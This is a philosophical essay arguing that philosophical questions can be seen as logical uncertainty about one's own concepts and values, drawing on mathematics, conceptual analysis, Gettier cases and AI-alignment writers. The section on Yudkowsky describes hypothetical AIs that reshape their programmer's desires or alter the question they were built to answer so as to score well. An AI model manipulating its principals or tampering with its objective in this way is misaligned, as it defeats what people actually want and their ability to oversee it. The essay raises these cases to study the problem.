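# Treating Philosophical Questions as Logical Uncertainty About One's Own Concepts and Values

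## What is it to be unsure of something you could settle by thinking?

Logical uncertainty is doubt about a statement whose truth or falsity already follows from things the doubter accepts. Resolving it takes more computation but no new observations. The usual examples come from mathematics, where a person can know all the axioms and rules of proof and still not know whether a conjecture is true. On one view, a person's own concepts, dispositions and values likewise already fix the answers to many philosophical questions, and the person stays unsure only because nobody has the time or computing power to work out everything those commitments imply. If so, a theory of how to reason about unproved mathematics should also describe, at least in part, how to reason about philosophy.

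### A coin and a number

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. There is already a fact about which side is up, but the people watching can't work it out by thinking; they have to see the coin. Doubt that only information from the world can remove is empirical uncertainty. Probability theory handles it well. Everyone starts by giving heads a probability of one half, then changes it to 1 or 0 when the hand comes off.

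Now take the number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and ask whether it is prime, that is, whether only 1 and the number itself divide it. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents that, he asserted, give primes of this form, and 67 was on it. He had evidently not checked them all. The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, points out that Mersenne knew very well how hard it was to test numbers of fifteen or twenty digits. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas found by an indirect method that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, though his method produced no factors. The factors had to wait until 31 October 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave them to the American Mathematical Society:

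2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The equation was as true in 1644 as in 1903. Mersenne understood the number and knew how to divide, and a person with enough patience and paper could have found the factors at any time by trying one divisor after another.

People nevertheless hold graded beliefs about such things, which seems sensible. Roughly one number in 46 of this size is prime, so someone who knew only the size might start out about 2 per cent confident that it is prime. Cole's method involved a table of remainders, and he wrote that repeated failure to reduce such a table to single primes gives "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that the number has factors. He was right to say "almost", since calculations of this kind can be wrong. Lucas had also announced that 2^89 − 1 was composite, but R. E. Powers proved in 1911 that it is prime.

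Most real doubts mix the two sorts. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer running a program that we know completely. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and we haven't done the calculation.

### Why probability theory leaves no room for the doubt

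*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) sets out the three standard axioms of probability. Every logical truth has probability 1. No statement has a probability below 0. If two statements logically exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose that A entails B, meaning that B cannot be false if A is true. Then A and not-B exclude each other, and the rest takes two lines:

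P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1

P(not-B) = 1 − P(B), and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B)

The first line follows from the third axiom and the fact that no probability exceeds 1. The second line holds because "B or not-B" is a logical truth and its two halves can't both be true.

So anyone who obeys the axioms of probability is at least as confident of a consequence as of whatever it follows from. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic gives them probability 1, and must therefore give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1, including Cole's equation. Mersenne, if he was certain of ordinary arithmetic, should have given his own claim about 67 a probability of 0. Philosophers call the assumption behind this result logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner gives every logical truth probability 1 and knows every consequence of what it believes.

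It is odd to require people to be certain of a truth they have not yet worked out. Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, to be less sure of it than of the axioms of arithmetic, and notes that the first proof Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) gives a simpler case. A first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables has to find out whether ((p → q) → p) → p is true whatever p and q may be. The student begins unsure and grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true. Nobody would call this student unreasonable, yet the probability axioms require certainty before the first row is filled in.

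Logical omniscience also rules out mathematical evidence. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed bound, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted, as many mathematicians would have been, to become more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two. But a logically omniscient reasoner would already have given Zhang's theorem probability 1, so learning it would change none of the reasoner's other probabilities.

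### Entailment is free and derivation is not

Entailment is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. A derivation is a series of steps that a person or a machine has to produce, each following from earlier ones by a simple rule. Dogramaci notes that for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", a suitable set of simple rules is enough in principle to derive everything the premises entail. However, producing a derivation can take a long time.

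The work of filling in a table like the student's can grow quickly. Each new letter in the formula doubles the number of rows, so a formula with 67 letters needs 2^67 rows, one more than Cole's number. A machine that filled in a billion rows a second would take about 4,700 years to finish. Many formulas have shortcuts, but looking for one also takes time.

Even with shortcuts, Cole had a lot of work to do. He knew that every factor of 2^67 − 1 must leave a remainder of either 1 or 1207 when divided by 1608, but that still left roughly 240,000 candidates up to the smaller of the two factors. He searched the natural numbers up to sixteen million and found nothing. He then looked for two squares whose difference was 2^67 − 1, since a² − b² is always (a + b) × (a − b), and any such pair would give him the factors. He used facts about remainders to choose which values of a to try. In one of the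 remaining series, with values 1,323,536,760 apart, the 287th step gave him the answer, a = 381,015,982,504. Corry explains that the often repeated story that the search took "three years of Sundays" comes only from Eric Temple Bell, an unreliable writer. However long it took, anyone can check the result with one long multiplication.

A bounded reasoner is one that has limited time and memory and has derived only some of what follows from its commitments. All actual people and computers are bounded reasoners.

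Many Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who treat the probability axioms as rules for rational confidence, grant all this and reply that logical omniscience is an ideal that real people only approach. David Christensen supports the reply with a story that Dogramaci retells. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Kelly's thinking has clearly gone wrong, and Christensen argues that removing every mistake of this sort would lead, in the limit, to logical omniscience.

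Dogramaci thinks this generalises too fast. Kelly ought to care whether a bear is about to attack her, but nobody ought to care about every theorem, and a mind that stored all the consequences of its beliefs would, as Gilbert Harman pointed out, fill up with clutter. On Dogramaci's account, a person must believe a consequence only if it matters to them, or should, and is either simple or already recognised. That seems right about Kelly, and it explains why Cole was not at fault in 1902, when he presumably cared about the factors but did not have them. Even if Christensen is right about the ideal, it would be of little use to Mersenne, who could learn from it only that the correct probability was either 0 or 1 and would have to factor the number to find out which.

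### Hacking and Gaifman on limited reasoners

Garrabrant and colleagues trace this difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, wrote that to comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the person could win.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year, Ian Hacking saw that the problem lay in the Dutch book argument, one of the main arguments for the axioms. According to this argument, a person is irrational if a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose. Suppose Mersenne pays 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 2^67 − 1 is prime. The number is not prime, so he loses his 90 cents in every situation consistent with arithmetic, and the argument counts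 him as irrational even though he has no way of seeing this. The bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the customer doesn't. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit Ellery Eells with noting this weakness.

Hacking's remedy was to change which possibilities count. In Pettigrew's version, a situation is personally possible for someone if nothing they have so far seen, worked out or otherwise realised has ruled it out. A bet is foolish if it does worse than some alternative in every personally possible situation. Mersenne had not ruled out that 2^67 − 1 was prime, so on this account his ticket may have been a bad buy without being irrational. The axioms change to match, so that a person must give a logical truth probability 1 once they know that it is a logical truth, and must add the probabilities of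 two statements once they know that the statements exclude each other. In Hacking's strict sense of "know", someone can know p, and know that p implies q, but not know q because they have never put the two together.

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman considers a reasoner who works with a limited set of sentences. The reasoner's probabilities need to be consistent only as far as derivations within that set can show. If the set leaves out the steps that lead from the axioms to Cole's equation, the reasoner can give the equation a middling probability without any fault. Once those steps are added, the probability has to change although nobody has observed anything, which is close to what happened to the mathematicians who heard Cole.

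Both proposals permit logical uncertainty but give little guidance on how uncertain to be. Hacking's rules alone would have let Mersenne give his claim about 67 a probability of 2 per cent or 99 per cent, as long as his other beliefs fitted with it. Garrabrant and colleagues criticise Hacking's approach for leaving open what probabilities to assign before a proof is found. Their own answer treats probabilities as prices in a market, and philosophers have tried other solutions.

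### A promise made by mistake

Ana promises to drive her neighbour to the airport at five on Saturday morning because she believes his car has broken down. He never told her so, and on Friday she sees him drive off in it. Does the promise still bind her?

Some of what Ana doesn't know is empirical, such as whether the neighbour guessed her mistake and kept quiet, or whether he has turned down another lift because he was relying on her. She can ask him. But even after learning everything she could want to know about the case, with nothing left to observe, she may still be unsure whether the promise binds.

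Perhaps, then, Ana's doubt is logical. She already has many beliefs about promises. For example, she thinks that a promise someone got from her by lying doesn't bind her, and that a promise doesn't lapse merely because keeping it is inconvenient. She also has views about fairness and about what people may expect of each other. Together, these beliefs may entail an answer about Saturday morning that she has not yet derived. If so, she is in roughly the same position with her question as Mersenne was with his.

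The comparison is not exact. Mersenne's axioms and rules were fixed, and when Cole produced two factors, anyone could check them by multiplying. Ana has no list of axioms for promising. If she reached an answer, it isn't obvious how her neighbour, or even Ana herself a week later, could check that she had derived it correctly. Her commitments may also entail neither answer. Her doubt would then be neither empirical nor logical, and thinking harder about what she already accepts would not remove it, so she would have to decide what to count as a binding promise.

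## What does the view say about philosophical questions, and who has held it?

Ana may be able to work out what she owes her neighbour, depending on how much her beliefs about promises already contain. People who compare philosophy with computation disagree about how much that is, and the computation view has three versions that differ in strength.

The weakest is the consequence claim, that some philosophical work consists of drawing out what follows from things a person already accepts. For example, Ana might trace her belief about promises obtained by lying back to the general principle that a promise binds only someone who knew the relevant facts. She might then see that this principle would free her from several promises she intends to keep. Few philosophers would deny that some philosophy works this way. Even Timothy Williamson, who denies that philosophy is about concepts, could accept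 it. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), he counts philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics, and mathematicians spend much of their time deducing things.

The fixed-answers claim, which is much stronger, is that a person's concepts, dispositions and values settle every philosophical question the person can ask, apart from whatever depends on facts about the world, and that reflection computes the answers. If this is right, Ana's question already has an answer, just as Cole's number had factors before he found them, and she could be wrong about it for years. Most of the argument over the computation view is about this claim.

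The modelling claim adds that logical induction, or some theory like it, correctly describes how a person's confidence should change as the computing goes on. None of the authors discussed below asserts this outright, so for now it is more a proposal than a position with known defenders. The closest is the entry *Logical Uncertainty* on the online forum LessWrong, whose definition covers the implications of any beliefs, including beliefs about promises. But its example is a digit of π, and Garrabrant and colleagues were also writing about mathematics.

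### Looking for what you already have

The idea that inquiry brings out something already in the inquirer is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*. After Socrates and Meno fail to define virtue, Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is, or recognise it if they find it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma. Someone who knows the answer has no need to inquire, and someone who doesn't know it can't inquire, because they don't know what to look for.

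Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth and that learning is really remembering. To show this, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He describes a square with sides two feet long and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy doubles the side to four feet, then sees that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits he doesn't know. Socrates draws diagonals, and the boy comes to agree that the square built on the diagonal of the original has an area of eight square feet.

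We can explain this without a previous life. The boy could tell that sixteen and nine were wrong, so he had a test for the answer before he had the answer. Mersenne was in the same position with his list of primes. The dilemma leaves out people who can recognise an answer they have not yet computed. Still, Socrates helped the boy a good deal by drawing the diagonal, and nothing suggests that the boy would have thought of it. Meno's own question is also harder, because he can't measure virtue. He can test a definition only by thinking of cases and asking himself what he would say about them.

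Philosophers met a similar puzzle, the paradox of analysis, in the twentieth century when they tried to explain what conceptual analysis is. C. H. Langford set it out in 1942 in an essay on G. E. Moore's work. Suppose someone offers the analysis "a brother is a male sibling". If the two phrases mean the same, the analysis seems to tell us no more than "a brother is a brother". If they don't mean the same, it is false. Every correct analysis would then be trivial, including analyses of knowledge and goodness, from which philosophers had hoped to learn something.

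Moore had used a related idea in 1903, in the open question argument. Anyone who asks "she is the mother of a parent, but is she a grandmother?" has not understood the word "grandmother". By contrast, "I approve of this, but is it right?" seems a sensible question, and the same goes for any other natural property put in place of approval. Moore concluded that no definition of a moral word in natural terms could be correct.

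Both arguments assume that people who understand a word can immediately see what it means. Michael Smith rejected this assumption in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, acquiring a concept means acquiring a large set of dispositions to infer and to judge. Someone who has the concept of red, for example, will reject certain tomatoes and stop at certain lights. An analysis is an attempt to describe all of these dispositions. People can have the dispositions without knowing the description, so they can learn something from a correct analysis. *Platitudes and opacity* (Eriksson and Francén 2024) takes up and extends Smith's account.

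Frank Jackson, one of Smith's teachers, built a method on a similar idea in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). The philosopher describes possible cases, asks what people would say about each, and uses their answers to infer the theory they implicitly hold. Jackson also thought that someone who had a concept and a complete enough description of the world in more basic terms could in principle work out by thought alone where the concept applies. In ethics, he relied on "mature folk morality", the theory that ordinary moral opinion would become after enough criticism and debate. This is close to the fixed-answers claim, although Jackson meant the opinion of a community rather than one person.

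Smith's book contains the best-known version of the idealized person. It holds that an action is desirable for someone if they would want to do it if they were fully rational. Smith revisits what full rationality involves in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). A fully rational person has no false beliefs and knows everything relevant. They want the means to their ends in proportion to how much they want the ends and how likely the means are to work. If vividly imagining something would make them want it, they want it. Their desires are also general and fit together as well as any set of desires could. The idealized person is an adviser to the actual person, not someone to copy. For example, if Ana is angry, a perfectly calm Ana wouldn't need a walk to cool down, but might advise the real Ana to take one.

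Smith also required that everyone who became fully rational would end up with the same basic desires, since otherwise what is desirable would vary from person to person. The fixed-answers claim does not require this. If Ana's commitments yielded one definite answer about Saturday and her neighbour's yielded another, then on Smith's account neither answer would show what is desirable. He left open whether anything meets this requirement. Thirty years later, Smith still defends a similar theory of value but thinks the book's approach to it is a dead end. He now thinks ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined, so he starts from what it is to be an agent in a world of causes and effects.

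### Being unsure of a concept you can use

Eriksson and Francén use the example of a chair to distinguish two kinds of doubt. A blindfolded person who sits down on something may be unsure whether it is a chair because they can't tell whether it has a back. Taking off the blindfold would resolve this doubt. But if they already know that the object has four legs, a seat and a back ten centimetres high, they may still not know whether to call it a chair or a stool, even though there is nothing left to find out about it. Eriksson and Francén call this second kind of doubt fundamental uncertainty. Ana is fundamentally uncertain about her promise once she has asked her neighbour everything she can think of.

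They explain it mainly by conceptual opacity, which means that someone can use a concept competently without knowing what it takes for something to fall under it. A person may be unsure whether a chair needs legs because they haven't yet considered enough real and imaginary chairs to find out which ones they are disposed to call chairs, and they know that they haven't. Even considering more cases may not be enough, because wishful thinking or a missed detail can distort a response.

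The standard philosophical example is knowledge. Many philosophers once thought that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and an older case of Bertrand Russell's raises the same problem. Someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and comes to believe that it is three o'clock. The belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that this person knows the time. A judgement like this about a particular case or principle is a verdict. As Eriksson and Francén point out, a new case can also make a person less certain. A defender of the old analysis might start to doubt it but still suspect that some way of reading the case would make it consistent with the analysis.

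This conflicts with standard probability theory in the same way as Mersenne's primes did. Suppose the correct analysis of "chair" is that a chair has the properties F1 to Fn. Eriksson and Francén accept that a person can be certain an object has F1 to Fn but unsure whether it is a chair, even though the two beliefs have the same content. If the analysis counts as a logical truth, the probability axioms rule this out. Only a reasoner who is not logically omniscient can have opaque concepts. This is perhaps the best reason to expect theories of logical uncertainty to apply to philosophy.

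Unlike Mersenne, the person with the chair has no fixed rules to work from and has to discover F1 to Fn by considering one object after another, much as someone might learn what a sealed program does by typing in inputs and reading the outputs. Each verdict takes some computing. The whole pattern of verdicts may be fixed in advance, but two hundred of them are only a sample and don't prove what the pattern is.

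Eriksson and Francén do not think that considering more cases removes all fundamental uncertainty. For a word like "water", the doubt may concern the nature of the thing, since people used the word before anyone discovered that water is H2O. For other words, the concept may not determine an answer. People who speak good English may waver indefinitely over whether a seat that floats in the air is a chair, because nobody ever had to decide. Eriksson and Francén suspect that many philosophical concepts have gaps like this, and that philosophers who fill one often think they have discovered something when they have changed the concept. So they accept much of the computation view but doubt the fixed-answers claim.

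### What speaks for the view

Philosophers do much of their work without observing anything. Gettier's paper was three pages long and reported no experiments, yet it persuaded most of his colleagues to give up an analysis of knowledge that many of them had accepted. Readers only had to consider his cases and notice what they thought. One would expect this to work if the answer depended on something already in the readers' minds, but not if it depended on some distant fact.

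The view also explains how people could be surprised by a correct account of their own concept. A bounded reasoner can learn something from such an account, just as mathematicians learned something from Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1. This contradicts the paradox of analysis, according to which nobody can learn anything from a correct account of a concept they already have.

The view also explains how competent people can make mistakes about their own concepts. The philosophers who accepted the old analysis of knowledge used the word "know" correctly every day but misdescribed their own usage, as people often do with grammar. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few could state the rule, and many would get it wrong if they tried. Someone who thinks meanings are transparent would have to say those philosophers didn't understand the word "know".

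These are advantages over the theory that understanding a word means knowing its definition, but they are not enough to establish the fixed-answers claim. A person whose commitments settled only half of the philosophical questions they could ask would also work from an armchair, be surprised by their findings and make mistakes. Surprise and error are common in every difficult subject, so a philosopher like Williamson can account for them too.

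### Yudkowsky's calculators

Questions about values carry an extra danger, because if the answer depends on the person asking, it may seem that whatever they end up wanting must be right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, tried to show in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) that this does not follow. He thought the philosopher Toby Ord had misunderstood him by summarising his position as "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed".

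He starts with an AI designed to do what its programmer wants. It scores one point for each unit of something the programmer weakly desires, two for each unit of something the programmer strongly desires, and nothing for anything else. If the programmer wants something hard to obtain, the AI will do best by altering the programmer to crave iron atoms and then making a lot of iron. Nobody would welcome this, but if a good future were just one in which people had what they wanted, we ought to ask to be altered to want something easy to obtain.

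Yudkowsky then describes two calculators, on each of which a user presses "2", "+" and "3". The first is built to compute "What is 2 + 3?", so any output other than 5 is a malfunction. The second is built to compute "What does this calculator output when you press '2', '+', and '3'?", so whatever it displays is correct, whether that is 5, 6 or 900. He thinks people are like the first calculator. Someone wondering what they should do is asking something more like what will save their people, how everyone can have more fun, and around a thousand other things. If they were instead trying to predict what they will decide, any decision would be right.

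In the last step, an adding calculator sets out to build an AI to answer its question. It is clever enough to do this but can't examine its own transistors. The question is in its circuits, but it is extremely complicated and has no simple approximation, and the calculator can't print it out. So the AI will have to study the circuits, find the question and answer it. If the designer instead rewarded the AI whenever its answer matched whatever the calculator happened to be asking, the AI could change the question to suit its answer. That would bring back the calculator whose every output is correct.

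The calculator that can't read its circuits illustrates conceptual opacity, applied to values rather than to concepts like "chair". The analogy also leaves room for moral error, because a person's decisions can fail to answer the question the person was asking. Yudkowsky allows that a good argument can change someone's values, and even what they count as a good argument, as long as all the changes come from the same starting point.

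In the comments, Ord asked where each person's question comes from. He wrote Q_P for person P's question, so that when P says "I should X", it means that X answers Q_P. If Q_P is whatever P would want after hearing all the best arguments, then Ord's original summary seems to have been right. If Q_P is something else, and P's preferences later change, did P mean something different by "should" before the change, or was P mistaken at one of the two times?

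Yudkowsky answered that this combined several questions. He said that evolution and culture caused Q_P, that an AI could learn it by studying P's brain, and that P can justify it only by appealing to Q_P itself. He also said that Q_P is an initial state that includes a specification of how it changes, and he called the result of extrapolating it EV_Q_P.

Ord tested this with an imaginary person, Mary, who currently values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would persuade her to value everyone's, and no further argument would then change her mind. Ord asked whether her question, Q_Mary, is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that Q_Mary contains both her present aim and her responsiveness to those arguments, that the extrapolated version may well be about everyone's pleasure, and that the ordinary word "should" refers to the extrapolated version. This reply is much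 closer to Ord's summary than the original post suggested. The remaining disagreement is about which changes count. The arguments count because Mary, as she is now, would accept being moved by them, while a drug with the same effect would not count.

Yudkowsky accepts the fixed-answers claim for morality only in part. He holds that the starting point is fixed but may not lead to a single result. People aren't very coherent to begin with, he wrote, and hearing the same things in different orders might leave them with different values. Whoever defines the extrapolation has to choose how to run it, which is itself a moral choice and open to moral criticism. They can't leave that choice to the extrapolated self, because a definition that refers to its own output "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything".

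Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophical method, accepts less of the view. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) he grants that in ethics it is hard to do better than to identify morality with a huge computation particular to human minds. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, seems different to him. A machine that follows the standard rules of probability and choice from a fixed set of starting probabilities could never find out that those probabilities were wrong. Dai's intuition is that such a machine would be defective, and that its error would be an error for any mind, but he asks how anyone could tell whether this intuition is correct. He later disputed with Yudkowsky whether morality is a matter of logic.

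Some writers accept the view for only part of a person's doubt. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, proposes replacing the broad idea of moral uncertainty with narrower ones. One is uncertainty about one's idealized values, which fits the computation view well. Another is having under-defined values, in which case there may be nothing yet for reflection to compute.

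### Acting before the answer is in

Ana can't wait for a perfect version of herself to finish thinking, because her neighbour's flight is on Saturday. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an agent can be guided by the result of such thinking without knowing it.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made precise an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named. The idea is to give an AI its goal by describing a process that would work out what is valuable, rather than by listing what is valuable. Christiano did not think his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

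In Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* the process is idealized reflection, an imagined course of thinking in which a person takes as long as they need, under good conditions, before giving a final verdict. One could use it to define the value of a possible world w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after idealized reflection

An agent would then look for the action that makes the expected value of U as large as possible. But this assumes that the agent knows what probabilities to give the different worlds, and what exactly it means to suppose that it performs an action, and decision theorists disagree about such things. Christiano's suggestion is to apply the definition to actions directly:

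U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after idealized reflection

The agent now looks for the action with the highest expected U′. The disputed questions of decision theory are among the questions the idealized person would settle along the way. An agent that is unsure what that person would conclude can still weigh the possibilities and act sensibly.

Some made-up numbers show how this works for Ana. Say she is 30 per cent confident that her final verdict would be that the promise binds. In that case she would rate driving to the airport at 6 and staying in bed at −10. If the promise doesn't bind, driving is a kindness that costs her some sleep, which she would rate at 4, and staying in bed gets a 5. Her expected values are then:

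Driving: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6

Staying in bed: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = 0.5

She should drive, even though she thinks the promise probably doesn't bind her. With these ratings, driving is better whenever she thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that it does.

Christiano admits that this feels like cheating, but argues that the AI still has to do all the hard reasoning, and the definition only saves people from committing to one theory of choice beforehand. That seems fair up to a point, but Ana already uses a piece of decision theory when she multiplies values by probabilities and adds them up, so an agent needs some working rule in the meantime.

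Christiano also responds to the worry that the idealized person would have to foresee the consequences of every action. He answers that the person needs to be only as wise as the AI they are guiding, because an action's hidden benefit can affect the AI's choice only if the AI can predict that the person would approve of the action. He is less sure that a real AI would work by scoring one action after another, and he considers this doubt the best remaining reason to study decision theory now.

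The definition also doesn't help Ana with the 30 per cent. She has to assign a probability to the outcome of a long piece of thinking that nobody has done, which is the kind of problem that theories of logical uncertainty address.

### Who should do the computing?

If the answers follow from a person's starting points, anyone able enough can work them out. Cole's factors would have been the same if a clerk had found them. Likewise, a reasoner with an accurate copy of Ana's concepts, values and ways of responding to arguments could work on her question without her. This is a large part of why the view interests people who write about AI. Christiano wanted to leave decision theory to an AI, because the AI should be able to do any work he would have done on it at least as well. In 2010 Dai thought that people who wanted to build an AI friendly to humans could either solve most of the outstanding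 problems in philosophy or understand how philosophy works well enough to program an AI to do it. He thought the second was slightly easier.

People who hope to automate philosophy have different computations in mind. In the AI Impacts essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis describes an algorithm central to philosophical thinking that derives new conceptual schemes, which divide part of reality into areas that people can study separately. If that is what philosophers do, a copy of Ana's present concepts might not be enough to start from.

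In 2026 some people still hoped to delegate philosophical questions to AIs, although those closest to the idea were cautious. In January, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, published the essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He uses the term "human-like philosophy" for philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of it sooner or later. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it, since an AI could know exactly how people would extend their ethics to a new situation and still reason differently.

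An AI's philosophy may need to be human-like, and not just correct, because there may be more than one correct way to extend existing moral practice to some questions. Carlsmith doubts that there is only one for the question of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that an AI extends the practice in their way, even if they can't say what their way is. In this case, the calculator has no direct access to its method of reflection or to its values. People may also have different methods, in which case someone has to decide whose the AI should copy.

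It would be hard to tell whether the AI had got it right. People can score a forecast once the date has passed, but as Carlsmith notes, they never get that kind of feedback in ethics. Asking people what they think may not help. An AI that was trying not to manipulate someone might foresee that their answer would depend on how it explained the situation. It would then have to decide which explanation was fair before it could learn what the person thought. Carlsmith thinks that people need to take the next few steps well, rather than solve all these problems now, and can use AIs to help with the later steps.

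In a forum comment, Dai wrote that settling what people should value seems to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it, and that the resulting account of how to reflect would have to be convincing enough that everyone eventually agrees with it. The research organisation Forethought interviewed him in June 2026. The topics included whether people need such a breakthrough before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the philosophical competence of the most advanced AIs is bound to lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

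In another interview with Forethought, Matthew Adelstein, who writes on ethics, discussed whether to tell AIs to do what humans would want on reflection or what is objectively good. He leans towards the second instruction, but expects the two to lead to the same result eventually. If they don't, an AI with a perfect copy of someone's starting points could compute everything that follows from them and still be wrong about what is good.

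## Are philosophical questions about our own concepts at all?

A perfect copy of someone's starting points could give a wrong answer about goodness only if goodness depends on something outside that person. Many philosophers think it does, and some think the same about knowledge. If they are right, the computation view's first premise, that the answers lie in the asker's own concepts and values, is false. Gettier's argument against the old definition of knowledge is a good test case because both sides accept his conclusion but disagree about what he discovered.

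### Ten coins and a Ford

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer had recently published close variants of this definition. Gettier assumed that someone can be justified in believing a falsehood, and that a person who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing the second too.

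In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that it is true. Gettier's reason is that the belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, while Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's.

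In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has had one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks three cities at random and forms three beliefs: that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Boston, that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, and that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Brest-Litovsk. Each follows from the claim that Jones owns a Ford. In fact Jones doesn't own one and is driving a rented car, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief about Barcelona is therefore true and justified, but again it isn't knowledge.

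In an older example from Plato, a skilful speaker persuades a jury of the truth about a crime that only an eyewitness could know about. *Epistemic Intuitions* (2007) asks whether the common response, that the jurors lack knowledge, tells us something about knowledge itself or only about the concept or unspoken theory of knowledge we already have.

### Jackson: a concept you had not fully used

Jackson takes the second option, which he and David Chalmers worked out in detail in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001). They use G for a description of the Ford case and K for the statement that Smith does not know that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. They argue that "if G, then K" is a priori, meaning that a person can know it without evidence from experience. Someone who has the concept of knowledge and learns that G is true can work out K without any more facts.

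Chalmers and Jackson also argue that people can judge whether a case counts as knowledge without having a definition of knowledge. Philosophers had spent four decades looking for a definition that survived every counterexample, without agreeing on one. Yet people could still judge the cases, and they rejected each new definition because of such judgements. On this account, having a concept is partly an ability to judge cases. Analysing the concept may produce better and better approximations without ever reaching a definition, although Jackson is more hopeful than Chalmers that it will reach one.

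This reading fits the computation view very well, since philosophers before 1963 could have judged the case of Smith and the Ford if they had thought of it. Some people do judge that Smith knows, and Jackson, in *On Gettier holdouts*, argues that there is no single right way to respond to these people.

Gettier's remark about whose coins make the belief true complicates this a little. Max Deutsch argues that reasons of this kind, rather than an intuitive response, support the verdict. Sękowski, in *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases*, replies that such reasons can support either applying our concept of knowledge in a certain way or adopting a particular concept of knowledge. Insofar as Gettier's readers were adopting a concept, they were improving on their old one, which need not have implied the verdict.

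### Williamson: a judgement about knowledge

Williamson thinks people learn about knowledge from Gettier. *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* (Williamson, 2025) describes how he came to this position. In a 2002 workshop talk in Fribourg, he treated intuition as a way of knowing things, much like seeing. When he wrote the talk up, he wanted simple examples from outside philosophy and could not find any. Each supposed intuition turned out to be a complicated conditional. For example, a reader of moral philosophy might say, "I am morally obliged to jump into the pond to save the drowning child", but there is no pond. The reader instead knows that they would be obliged to jump in if they were in that situation.

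People know conditionals like this all the time, for example that if I had dropped the soup bowl, there would have been a mess. We work this out by imagining the drop and using our experience of bowls and soup to predict what would happen next. Williamson argues at length in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that philosophers use the same ability to judge imaginary cases. Anyone who saw people setting their watches by a stopped clock would judge that they didn't know the time. Imagining the scene leads us to the same judgement, without any special faculty of intuition.

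He used to demonstrate this on his audiences. He would begin a lecture by explaining that he wasn't using PowerPoint because the one time he had tried it had been a complete disaster. Later he would admit that this was a lie and that he had never given a PowerPoint presentation. The audience had believed, correctly and with good reason, that he had never given a successful one, but they hadn't known it, because they had inferred it from something false. This real case refutes the old definition of knowledge just as well as Gettier's stories do.

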